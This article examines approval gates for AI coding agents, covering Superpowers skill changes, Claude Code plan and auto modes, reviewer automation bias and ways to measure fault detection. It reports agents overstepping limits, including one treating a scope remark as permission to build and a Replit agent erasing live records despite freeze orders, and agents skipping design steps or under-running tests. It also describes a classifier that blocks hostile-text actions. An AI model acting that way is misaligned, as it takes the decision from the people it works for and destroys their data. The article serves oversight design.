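Later releases changed both the approval and the sorting, according to the notes in Releasebot:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1 | September 19 | Approval of an idea or its scope no longer counts as approval of a plan the person hasn't seen |
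| 7.0.0 | October 10 | The agent does quick, clear tasks at once and agrees small changes in chat |
| 7.0.1 | October 21 | Even a small change gets a short design document, and the agent waits for approval |
| 7.0.2 | November 3 | If a request leaves nothing open, the agent's first message is a short design to approve |

The September change followed a session in which the agent took "that scope is ok" as permission to start generating files. Version 6.4.1 also removed the check-ins with the person that a single session used to make every few tasks while carrying out a plan. The session now runs the whole plan and has one review at the end. The maintainers were therefore concentrating human approval at the start of the work.

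Version 7.0.0 improved the sorting in one way, because the agent now judged the size of a task after finding out what the person wanted. But sorting errors became more serious. Suppose 40 requests a month contain a decision the person would want to make, and the agent mistakes four of them for quick, clear tasks. The person would see four short designs in version 6.3.0, but four finished changes in version 7.0.0.

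Many users soon complained that the new questions were annoying and formulaic, since every session opened with an offer to skip the questions and then a generic one. Some also saw the agent skip the design document and start building. Version 7.0.1 addressed both complaints by making the agent read the project before asking anything and wait for approval before building. An agent can ask fewer questions and still wait for approval, and version 7.0.2 went further in the same direction.

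It is less clear whether any task is exempt now. In early December, a copy of *brainstorming* on the skills.sh registry still exempted requests that include everything that matters, such as "make the icon cornflower blue". For these, the agent is supposed to do the task and then report what it did. The copy has no version number, so it may be older than 7.0.2. The notes for that version describe a short design for approval even when a request leaves nothing open. The two rules could both be current if the exemption covers trivial requests and the short design is for bigger requests that leave nothing open.

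Trivial, fully specified tasks are most likely still exempt. A team that wants every change to wait for approval should read its installed skill file and test it with a trivial request. The summary on the registry page is unreliable because it describes an older version that required approval for every change.

This exemption depends on missing information instead of the size of the change. That is closer to what matters, because a one-line change can leave more important questions open than a long list of renamed files. But the agent still decides whether anything is missing, and so whether it can skip the conversation. It has to base that decision on its belief about what the person wants, which the same skill warns "is usually thinner than it feels".

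### Sorting by risk

In its training lesson on plan mode, Anthropic recommends that engineers approve the plans for routine changes themselves and send anything the organisation considers higher risk to a technical lead or architect. At an earlier stage, the product owner decides whether a spec is ready to build and consults a technical lead about higher-risk work. Anthropic specifies that a person always makes this decision.

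A team could require approval for every change but choose the approver according to the change's risk. A one-line edit to the payment settings might go to an architect, while an engineer could approve a 500-line internal report alone. The team could still use the size of a change to decide how long its design needs to be.

Anthropic leaves each organisation to define higher risk. A general definition such as "anything that could harm customers" would again leave the agent to judge its own task. A list of specific systems, such as payments, logins and stored personal data, leaves less to judgement, and software can check some of it. In Claude Code, a team can write an "ask" rule that makes the harness prompt a person before a particular tool or command runs, even in auto mode. The prompt covers one action, not the design, but it can alert the person that supposedly routine work has reached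 a sensitive system.

Sending work to senior people also creates a queue for the few who can approve it. If the list of risky systems grows to cover half the team's changes, the architect will have less time for the dangerous ones.

### The case against a separate planning step

Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, argues that planning with an agent encourages people to ask for too much. When the AI does all the work, adding end-to-end encryption or splitting a small program into five services seems to have no downside. Kellogg compares this to giving brilliant engineers an unfamiliar problem without enough time to understand it, and says they reliably produce an overcomplicated solution. The argument is based on experience, and an approval gate could either reduce or increase the excess. A reviewer can reject unnecessary services when reading a short design, but discussing the design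 can also prompt people to add more.

*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) describes the failure of Nuanced, a desktop coding app based on planning. The user discussed an idea with the app, which pointed out ambiguities and unresolved decisions. The discussion produced a lasting plan, and the app then built the software and checked it against the requirements.

Early users had little interest in reading the plans, which were long, and Nadeem found AI-generated text painful to read. The team added a Spec Tour of the important parts, but this only put more text on the screen. Nadeem questioned the purpose of the full spec if it needed a shorter version before anyone could use it.

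Another problem was that Nuanced made people finish thinking before they could build. People often understand part of a problem, try something, and learn from the result what to ask next. This objection applies to any hard gate, even one that requires only a two-sentence design. The spike path in Superpowers partly answers it by letting the agent write throwaway code to learn something before the person approves the real design. But the person still has to know what question to ask, and Nadeem argues that building often reveals questions nobody had thought of.

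Nadeem also points to better models. They had become good at exploring a codebase and making reasonable assumptions, so Nuanced didn't need to ask the user about decisions a model could make reliably. Other developers seem to have reached similar conclusions. The makers of Amp, another coding agent, have reportedly removed its plan mode. mcp.directory's *Superpowers in 2026* (2026) describes a Reddit thread from just after the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in which some users had abandoned Superpowers and others had made their own versions. It concludes that brainstorming and planning before implementation are still worthwhile, but that installing the whole collection as an always-on system is no longer the obvious choice.

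### Instructing the agent and understanding the software

Nadeem says plan modes served two purposes, giving agents precise enough instructions and helping people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks better models are quickly making the first obsolete, while the second matters more than ever because people run more agents at once.

The history of Superpowers fits this distinction. In version 6.1.0, the maintainers deleted guidance that modern agents already followed. Version 6.4.2 describes the reader of an implementation plan as a capable engineer, while earlier versions assumed someone with "zero context, questionable taste". The maintainers have shortened the agent's instructions, but they strengthened the approval step again after relaxing it in 7.0.0.

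A better model can find more facts in the code and choose more sensible defaults, but it still can't find out what a person wants if they haven't said it or haven't decided. *SWE-Clar* found that full requirements helped as much as a better model. The claim that better models need fewer instructions therefore supports shortening plans, but it is a poor reason to remove the person's decision.

Nadeem, however, doesn't defend the gate and considers plan modes the wrong tool for preserving people's understanding. Others think the planning conversation can preserve it. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, recommends using plan mode with a skill called grill-me, which questions users exhaustively about what they want so that they understand the task before the agent produces anything. The developer crisu83 wants the agent to build the plan one step at a time and let the user react to each step,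 which reveals its assumptions while they are still easy to change.

A gate can work this way because it requires a decision before code is written, not a long document. Nuanced is also a single product that had several problems at once, and its founder's account gives no usage figures. Its failure is better evidence against long generated specs than against stopping for approval.

### When auto mode is the default

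On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile text that Claude has read. By default, it also blocks deploying to production and merging code that no person has approved. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

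The classifier replaces most permission prompts, but not design approval. It can check an action against the request, but not whether the request expressed what the person wanted. It also doesn't check ordinary edits in the project folder, such as one that makes `client.py` resend payments. Permission prompts were unlikely to catch that mistake either, so replacing them loses little design review. But users on the default settings used to see each edit before it happened, and may now see nothing until the work is finished. Anthropic warns against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

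Auto mode and a design gate can work together. A user can type `/plan` before a single request. When the plan is ready, the user can choose to approve it and continue in auto mode.

Since version 2.1.203, Claude has been able to make routine pushes directly to a project's main branch in auto mode without asking, although the classifier still checks each push for dangers such as leaked secrets. If there is no gate and a company automatically deploys whatever reaches that branch, customers could be using a change before anyone has approved its design or read its code. Telling Claude not to push helps only until the harness compresses the conversation and loses that message. It is more reliable to protect the branch on the server or add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

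## How carefully do people review what an AI proposes?

A design gate helps only if the reviewer notices when a design is wrong. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Developers evidently treat a plan differently from a request to run a command, but neither figure shows how many bad designs they catch.

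### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and called the habit "approval fatigue". But most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 designs have a serious fault.

| Reviewer | Designs approved | Faulty designs stopped |
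|---|---|---|
| Spots every fault | 95% | 50 |
| Rejects one design in 20 at random | 95% | 2 or 3 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, and only someone who knows which designs were faulty can tell them apart. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people are not approving them automatically, but it does not show how carefully they review them. A user may reject a plan because it is wrong or too long, or because they have changed their mind, and may object to a small fault while missing a large one.

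People let the agent run without asking for approval more often as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises a study in which new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to check fewer individual actions and intervene when something looks wrong. According to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default they disliked.

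How carefully a person reviews commands is also a poor guide to how carefully they review other things. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 developers reported reading every line of generated code before running it, and the more careful readers reported accepting fewer bugs (ρ=−0.53).

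### Automation bias, fatigue and expertise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with less scrutiny than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for example by approving a design that wrongly describes resending payments as safe. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag, for example by not noticing that a design for retries leaves out payments.

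Reviewers who are tired or lack expertise can make the same mistakes with a colleague's design. Fatigue reduces attention whoever the author is, and someone who doesn't know why resending a payment is dangerous will miss the problem even when fully alert. A team can address fatigue by asking for fewer decisions and lack of expertise by choosing another reviewer, but neither change stops a rested expert from trusting the agent too much.

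Researchers can isolate automation bias by asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this with an identification task. Members of the general public abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. The rates may be higher at a design gate, where reviewers often have no answer of their own.

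Many experiments on automation bias use participants who have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. This is encouraging for design approval, where developers review designs for their own product.

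The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Objecting at a design gate also takes more work than approving, since a person can approve with one keystroke but has to explain an objection and then read a revised design.

### Experiments with known faults

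Experiments that measure how often developers catch faults in AI-written software designs are hard to find, and the closest ones use other material. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) showed people an AI agent's plans for everyday tasks in areas such as finance and travel. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) used one-line specifications of what must be true after a function has run. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had programmers build small functions with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied tests didn't detect. Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into a session of ordinary permission prompts.

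| What people judged | Participants | Faults noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for everyday tasks | 248 people recruited online | 3% to 27%, depending on the plan and the group |
| One-line specifications | 86 Python programmers | 49% |
| Finished code | 36 programmers | 39% noticed and fixed |
| Commands | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% |

The figures for plans make people look more careless than they were, because they count everyone who trusted an imperfect plan. One of the three imperfect plans still led to the right result in more than 70% of runs when nobody edited it, so trusting it was often reasonable. Another never worked unedited, because it put two actions into a single step and the agent carried out only one of them. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it. It covered everything in the task, so they couldn't have found the flaw by comparing it with the request.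 They would have had to predict that the agent would skip an action.

The result for specifications is more worrying for a design gate. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the sound specifications but only 49% of the faulty ones, no better than chance, and they were equally confident about both. One faulty specification described a function that lists the items two lists have in common. It rejected the correct answer whenever an item in both lists appeared more than once in the first. Such a specification can seem to match the description even when a reader compares the two phrase by phrase.

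In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers went beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden fault. In 23 of those 65, though, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, but a generic check probably wouldn't. In five other cases, a programmer's check produced output that revealed the fault, but the programmer didn't recognise it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a fault in place.

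Programmers with more expertise fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A team choosing a reviewer should therefore probably value knowledge of the subject over frequent use of agents.

In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts, which fits the usual pattern of fatigue. Some of the decline could also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that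 confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the classifier still let 11% through.

Designs arrive less often than permission prompts, so this kind of fatigue should matter less at a design gate. It could still affect someone who starts the day with a dozen designs to review. Kaufman and Murali limited each participant to ten specifications because pilot participants began to lose attention after ten.

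None of these experiments varied how much time people had. Programmers who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

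### Long plans and rewritten plans

Practitioners often blame the documents. In *A Rave Review of Superpowers (for Claude Code)*, Schwartz complains that plan mode produced a giant plan and rewrote the whole thing after each comment. The reader then has to work out what changed, whether the agent understood the comment, and whether it altered something they had already accepted. A list of changes since the last version would save much of this work.

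Nadeem also blames the pacing and heavy structure of AI-generated specs, which made them hard to read. Even with a heading for every topic, such a spec can make it easy to miss the one decision that needs a person's attention.

These are personal accounts, and none of the experiments above compared long designs with short ones. The results for one-line specifications show that reviewers can miss faults even in a short text. A short design leaves the reviewer more time for each decision, but the reviewer still has to know what to check.

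An AI-written summary may not reduce the work of reviewing a design. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, by a similar amount for small and large pieces. It attributes the increase to programmers having to compare the code with what the AI told them, in addition to understanding it. Someone who reads a summary of a design may likewise have to check it against the design.

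### Do the remedies work?

Schwartz prefers how Superpowers stages a design. The person compares options, agrees to a sketch of perhaps a dozen bullet points, and then gets the full document. This lets the person reject a wrong direction before reading the details. The order is sensible, but it is hard to find controlled tests of whether comparing alternatives helps people catch faults in software designs.

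Some evidence supports dividing a long description into sections and directing attention to doubtful lines. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates finished code into plain language, groups it into collapsible blocks and attaches questions to lines that may not match the request. About 82% to 83% of the bugs examined were visible in the plain-language version. For most of those, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it. The tool produced more correct programs than three other methods, but mostly in tests with simulated users who had access to the right answer. Only eight people took part in the main test with real users. A design written before the code would also contain less detail, so fewer bugs would be visible in it.

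In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that people had to answer before giving their final verdict on an AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, either from a list or in their own words. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just pressed a button to proceed.

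The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and significantly fewer than the group that considered what might fail. But neither group differed clearly from the people who answered no questions. However, a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions question to lower accuracy. That analysis also reversed which tasks were hardest, so it may have counted wrong answers as right. The experiment therefore gives a team little reason to expect a compulsory question to improve its reviews, though it suggests some questions work better than others.

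*Trusting the Tool* cites better evidence that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Before opening a design at the gate, the reviewer could note what it must get right.

Extra comments from an AI have generally not helped reviewers. In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, explanations of the specifications brought no overall benefit, and poor explanations made people more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) compares how people inspected requirements with and without a language model, and also reports a negative effect.

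Involving people more can also do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, some participants could edit the plans. Their edits raised the worst plan's score from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the scores of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Any test of a remedy should therefore include sound designs, to check whether reviewers make them worse.

### Measuring a team's own detection rate

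A team can estimate how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), Hutchison, Patel and colleagues did this with a tool that suggests code to programming students. The tool occasionally suggested a wrong line, such as one that lowered a counter instead of raising it. Among 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones (ρ=0.73). Some of that correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones.

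*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) had an agent plant nine faults in each of 47 real design documents: three missing decisions, three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in the conversation, and three faults visible in the document itself. The table applies these categories to the retries in `client.py`, with invented results for ten faults of each kind.

| Kind of fault | Example | Caught | 95% range for the true rate |
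|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | One section allows three attempts and another allows five | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Conflict with the conversation | The person ruled out resending payments, but the design includes it | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Missing decision | The design doesn't say what happens after the last attempt fails | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| All faults | | 18 of 30 | 42% to 75% |

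The overall estimate is 60%, but the range includes 73%, the break-even point for the gate in the earlier time calculation. So even 30 planted faults are too few to show whether that gate saves time. With 120 faults and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to 51–68%. These ranges treat every fault as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if two or three people review all the designs.

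The result depends as much on the choice of faults as on the reviewers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the hidden faults in one task and 75% in another. A second person should confirm that each planted fault is real and that the reviewer has enough information to find it. Old designs are a good source of realistic faults because the team can look for mistakes that someone later had to correct in the code.

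Each altered design should contain only one planted fault, and most designs should contain none. Frequent faults could keep reviewers unusually alert and make the measured detection rate too high. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the groups were small. If one design in ten contains a planted fault, the team needs 300 designs to collect 30 results.

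Reviewers should know that planted faults will appear, but not when. The warning may make them more careful than usual, but secretly testing colleagues could do more harm to trust than the measurement is worth. The team must keep an unaltered copy of each design, reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer has decided, and make sure the agent never builds from the altered version. A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. The team should also record mistaken objections to sound designs, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every fault.

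A team could use the same method to test whether shorter designs help reviewers catch more faults, by assigning each planted fault at random to a long or a short version of a design. It would need about 97 faults in each format for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, which is more than most teams could collect in a few months.

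## What must a reviewer do for an approval to count?

To decide whether a particular approval is good enough for the agent to start building, a team needs a standard it can apply to that one decision. A detection rate isn't enough because it measures how a reviewer performs over many designs.

### Four possible standards

The weakest standard requires only a click. If software enforces the gate, this prevents an agent from starting on its own authority or treating silence as consent. But a click doesn't show that the reviewer read the design, or even that they clicked on purpose.

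A team can require the reviewer to explicitly approve a design they have seen. This rules out accidental approval and approval of anything vaguer than a design, such as an idea or a list of features. The reviewer may still have skimmed the text, and the design may leave important questions open.

A stricter standard requires the reviewer to make every open decision. "Looks good" wouldn't count, because it doesn't settle, for example, whether a payment should be sent again after a timeout. This standard also leaves a record of what the reviewer chose. However, it covers only the decisions somebody thought to list, and a reviewer can accept every recommended answer without thinking.

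Under the strictest standard, an approval counts only if the reviewer can explain and defend the design. The reviewer must be able to say what the software will do in a given case, why this approach is better than the alternatives, and what would make it the wrong choice. This rules out a reviewer who reads carefully but lacks the knowledge to judge. A colleague can test a reviewer's understanding in a minute by asking, for example, "If a payment request times out, how many payment requests does the client send?"

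Under a related test from Anthropic, an engineer who never saw the conversation should be able to build the change from the plan alone. A plan can pass this test even if the person who approved it never read it.

A design can be wrong even if the reviewer can defend it, and experiments that compare these standards are hard to find. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much time each standard takes. For every change, a sensible minimum is that the reviewer has seen the design, explicitly approves it, and answers any decisions it leaves open. Checking that the reviewer can explain and defend the design takes the most time, so it makes sense to reserve that check for changes that would be hard to undo.

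### The EU's standard for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ordinary coding tools aren't in that category. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

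In the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it "during the period in which they are in use". The provider must also enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system"
- "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
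- "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output"
- "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", and to "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces
- "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or stop it safely

This is closest to the explain-and-defend standard, because it combines understanding with the power to refuse. But Article 14 mainly requires the provider to make good oversight possible. It doesn't make overseers prove they understood anything, and it doesn't generally require a person's approval before the system acts.

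The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same three conditions for anyone who oversees a high-risk system for the organisation using it, and adds "the necessary support".

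If a team uses a coding agent to build a hiring system, Article 14 will apply to the hiring system. Approving the system's design won't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use.

Regulators also need to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists to expensive trials of overseers' effectiveness. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends assessing people after their training and building in a "forced error mode" that tests whether they trust the system too much. This mode is much like planting faults in designs.

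### "That scope is ok"

A team also has to define what an approval covers. In the session that led to the September 2026 change to Superpowers, the agent treated "that scope is ok" as permission to start building, according to the notes in Releasebot.

A scope lists what a project will include. Suppose an agent proposes a recipe app with search and favourites but no user accounts, and the person says the scope is fine. That approval settles the features, but not whether the app runs on a phone or in a browser, or where it stores the recipes.

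The gate's earlier wording made this mistake easy. A copy of the Superpowers skill from before the change forbade implementation until the agent had explained its intentions and the person had agreed. An agent that had listed the features could reasonably conclude it had met this condition.

Version 6.4.1 therefore requires approval of the plan itself. A person can't approve a plan they haven't seen, because they had no chance to reject anything in it. The October version of the skill, which the Smithery registry carries, applies the same reasoning to details: "A default they never heard is one they couldn't reject." So the agent must record its choices as its own, not as things the person agreed to.

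Two gaps remain. The first is in *Writing Plans*, the Superpowers planning skill. It has the agent ask in one message whether the plan is right and which of two methods to use to build it. Someone who replies "Native", the name of one method, has picked a method without saying whether the plan is right. Asking for approval separately avoids this ambiguity.

The other gap is that the October skill drops the gate if the person opts out of its questions. Someone who says "skip the questions" may want fewer interruptions but still expect to see a design.

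### Tying approval to one saved version

The agent may change the design after the reviewer has seen it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of slides about agents that act on outside systems, recommends that an approval cover "one exact effect" and "never a goal".

The slides illustrate the danger with a July 2025 incident in which an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent was working on a project for the company SaaStr and ran a destructive database change despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. One missing safeguard the slides list is having a person see the exact change before it runs.

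In the recommended method, the agent first prepares a complete description of what it will do, and a person approves it. To publish a quiz, for example, the agent lists the course, the student, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes the code. Just before acting, the program computes the digest again and stops if it has changed. Each approval also names the approver, works only once and expires after 15 minutes.

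A team can apply most of this to designs with Git, the version-control system that most software projects use. Git gives each saved version an identifier computed from its contents. The approval record can contain the identifiers of the design and of the code it was written for, the approver's name, and the approver's answers to the open decisions. A hook can block edits if the design no longer matches the record. A 15-minute limit would be too short for a build that takes hours, so a design's approval should instead expire when the code it depends on changes.

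Plannotator, a tool for reviewing agents' plans, makes versions easier to compare by saving every draft and highlighting the differences. Its documentation advises the reviewer to check that a revision addresses their feedback, keeps decisions that were already correct and adds no unsupported assumption. It also warns that this local history "is not an identity or policy record". If colleagues may need to refer to the decision later, the team should commit the exact text to Git.

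### A worked example: retries in `client.py`

The request from the UT Austin course is to add retries to `client.py` with exponential backoff. Suppose the agent proposes this design, which is invented, as are the other numbers in this example:

> The client will retry a failed request up to three times, waiting 1, 2 and 4 seconds. A new test will check that the client retries a failed request.

The text leaves open or gets wrong all four decisions implicit in the request, but it is short and clear, and a hurried reviewer could easily approve it.

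| Hidden decision | The reviewer's question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures to retry | A wrong password will fail every time. Does the client keep trying? | Retry only timeouts, dropped connections and replies that the server is temporarily unavailable |
| What the limit counts | The page that uses this code gives up after 20 seconds. Can the retries take longer? | Stop after three attempts or 15 seconds, whichever comes first |
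| Which operations are safe to repeat | If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, does the customer pay twice? | Retry only GET requests, which read data |
| What test would prove it | Would the proposed test pass if the client also retried payments? | Yes, so the design needs more tests |

Suppose each attempt can take 10 seconds before it times out. If "up to three times" means three retries after the first attempt, the client could take 47 seconds in total, with 40 seconds for the four attempts and 7 seconds of waiting between them. If it means three attempts altogether, the total could still be 33 seconds. Both are longer than the page will wait, so clarifying the count wouldn't be enough.

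The decisions also affect each other. A timeout is a good reason to retry when the client is only reading data, but not when it is making a payment. A reviewer who decided which failures should trigger a retry without considering payments could approve a design that charges a customer twice.

A less obvious problem with the tests is that one checking that a timed-out payment request is sent only once will pass on the existing code, which never retries anything. It can fail only after the agent has written the retry loop. In the sample plan in UT Austin's Superpowers slides, this test doesn't appear until the third task. To show that retries are missing, the agent needs a different test, in which the server is unavailable twice and then responds. The existing client returns an error, while the new one should return the response.

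The corrected design might read:

> The client retries GET requests after a timeout, a dropped connection or a reply that the server is temporarily unavailable. It makes at most three attempts, waiting 1 and then 2 seconds between them, and stops after 15 seconds in total. It sends all other requests once. When the client gives up, callers get the same error as they do now. The tests check that a GET request succeeds on the third attempt, a POST request that times out is sent only once, a wrong password fails immediately, and a server that never answers causes an error within 15 seconds. This change does not include retrying payments, which would need a change to the payment server.

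Anyone can read this in under a minute. A reviewer who has to defend it should be able to explain why it excludes PUT and DELETE requests. Web standards define both as safe to repeat, but a particular server may not follow the standards.

### A checklist for the reviewer

The same approach works for other designs, with a question for each part.

| Part of the design | Question | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
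| Intent | What problem will this solve, and for whom? | The agent can't find an unstated purpose in the code |
| Alternatives | What other approaches did the agent reject, and why? | A reviewer who sees one option may not notice that there was a choice |
| Interfaces | What will other code have to do differently? | A mistake here affects code outside the change |
| Risks | What could this break, and which step is most dangerous? | The reviewer can spend the most time where a mistake would do the most damage |
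| Tests | Which test fails now and will pass only if the feature works? | A test that already passes can't show that the feature is missing |
| Exclusions | What must the agent leave alone? | Without a stated limit, extra work can look like part of the job |

The questions about risks and rejected options come from Anthropic's lesson on plan mode. UT Austin's course makes the person responsible for exclusions and for trade-offs between interfaces.

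Interfaces need exact names as well as a general description, because in the Superpowers workflow a separate agent may build each task and see only its own part of the plan. *Writing Plans* gives the example of a function called `clearLayers()` in one task and `clearFullLayers()` in another. Each task looks correct by itself, but the two don't work together.

The plan should also specify which tests the agent must run at the end. When a task named a single test file, agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 test sessions, according to the Superpowers notes in Releasebot. They could therefore miss a test they had broken elsewhere. The skill now requires them to run the project's whole suite and report every failure.

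For a small change such as a thicker border, the reviewer can answer all six questions in one sentence. For a larger change, the reviewer should write the answers down, because ticking a box takes no more thought than clicking "approve". Even with written answers, the checklist may not improve detection, since the experiment on compulsory questions found no clear benefit.

### Who should review which changes?

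The AI Act's three conditions of competence, training and authority are also useful for choosing who reviews a design. For a payments design, for example, the reviewer needs the competence to know what happens when a payment times out and the authority to delay the release. An engineer or a manager may have only one of these.

The engineer who requested a change is usually the right reviewer if it affects only one program and is easy to undo, because they know what they wanted. If the change alters an interface, someone responsible for the code on the other side should also agree. Anthropic sends higher-risk plans to a technical lead or architect, but a team can sometimes ask that person a single question instead of sending the whole design. In the retry example, the maintainer of `client.py` can approve the design once someone from the payments team answers the question about double charges.

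In *Anthropic's AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Louis Claxton (2026) warns that teams lose much of the speed they gain from agents if they keep all their old approvals and handoffs. This warning is a reason to involve senior people selectively.

UT Austin bases the level of approval on an action's consequences and how easily someone can reverse it, not on how hard it is to program. Reversible work in a local copy needs no approval, sending email or deploying software needs one person's approval, and deleting data needs two people's or an emergency procedure. A design gate requires approval even for local code, but the same scale can determine how many reviewers a design needs. For example, a one-line script that deletes old customer accounts should have two reviewers. They should decide separately, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved may rely on that colleague's judgement.

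### From approval to finished code

When a plan is ready, Anthropic's Claude Code normally offers three choices:

- "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and lets Claude edit without asking about each change.
- "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan, but the person reviews each edit.
- "No, keep planning" leaves the code alone while the person explains what to change.

If auto mode isn't available, the first option accepts edits automatically instead. If the session started with permission checks bypassed, that option bypasses them again for the rest of the session.

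With each approval, the reviewer therefore accepts the plan as right and chooses how closely to supervise the work. The plan covers one job, but the permission mode also applies to later requests until someone changes it.

The reviewer can also press Ctrl+G to edit the plan before approving it. An optional setting adds a choice to approve the plan and clear the conversation that produced it. A reviewer who picks this choice should first check that the plan contains every answer they gave in chat, because Claude may no longer have access to the conversation.

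Approving a plan doesn't authorise everything the agent might do afterwards. In auto mode, the classifier still blocks Claude by default from approving its own pull request (a proposal to merge code) or disabling the project's automated checks.

After the build, a reviewer should compare the code with the design in both directions. They first look for missing requirements by finding the code that implements each statement in the retry design and the test that checks it. They then match each change in the diff to a statement, which exposes additions that the design didn't include, such as a new setting that lets callers turn on retries for payments. Software can help by listing changed files that the plan didn't mention.

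The comparison works only if the reviewer has the right versions. Before version 6.4.1, one method in Superpowers could make it look as though the agent had deleted files that colleagues had recently added to the main codebase. An agent that had saved its work in the wrong place could also get a clean review because the diff was empty.

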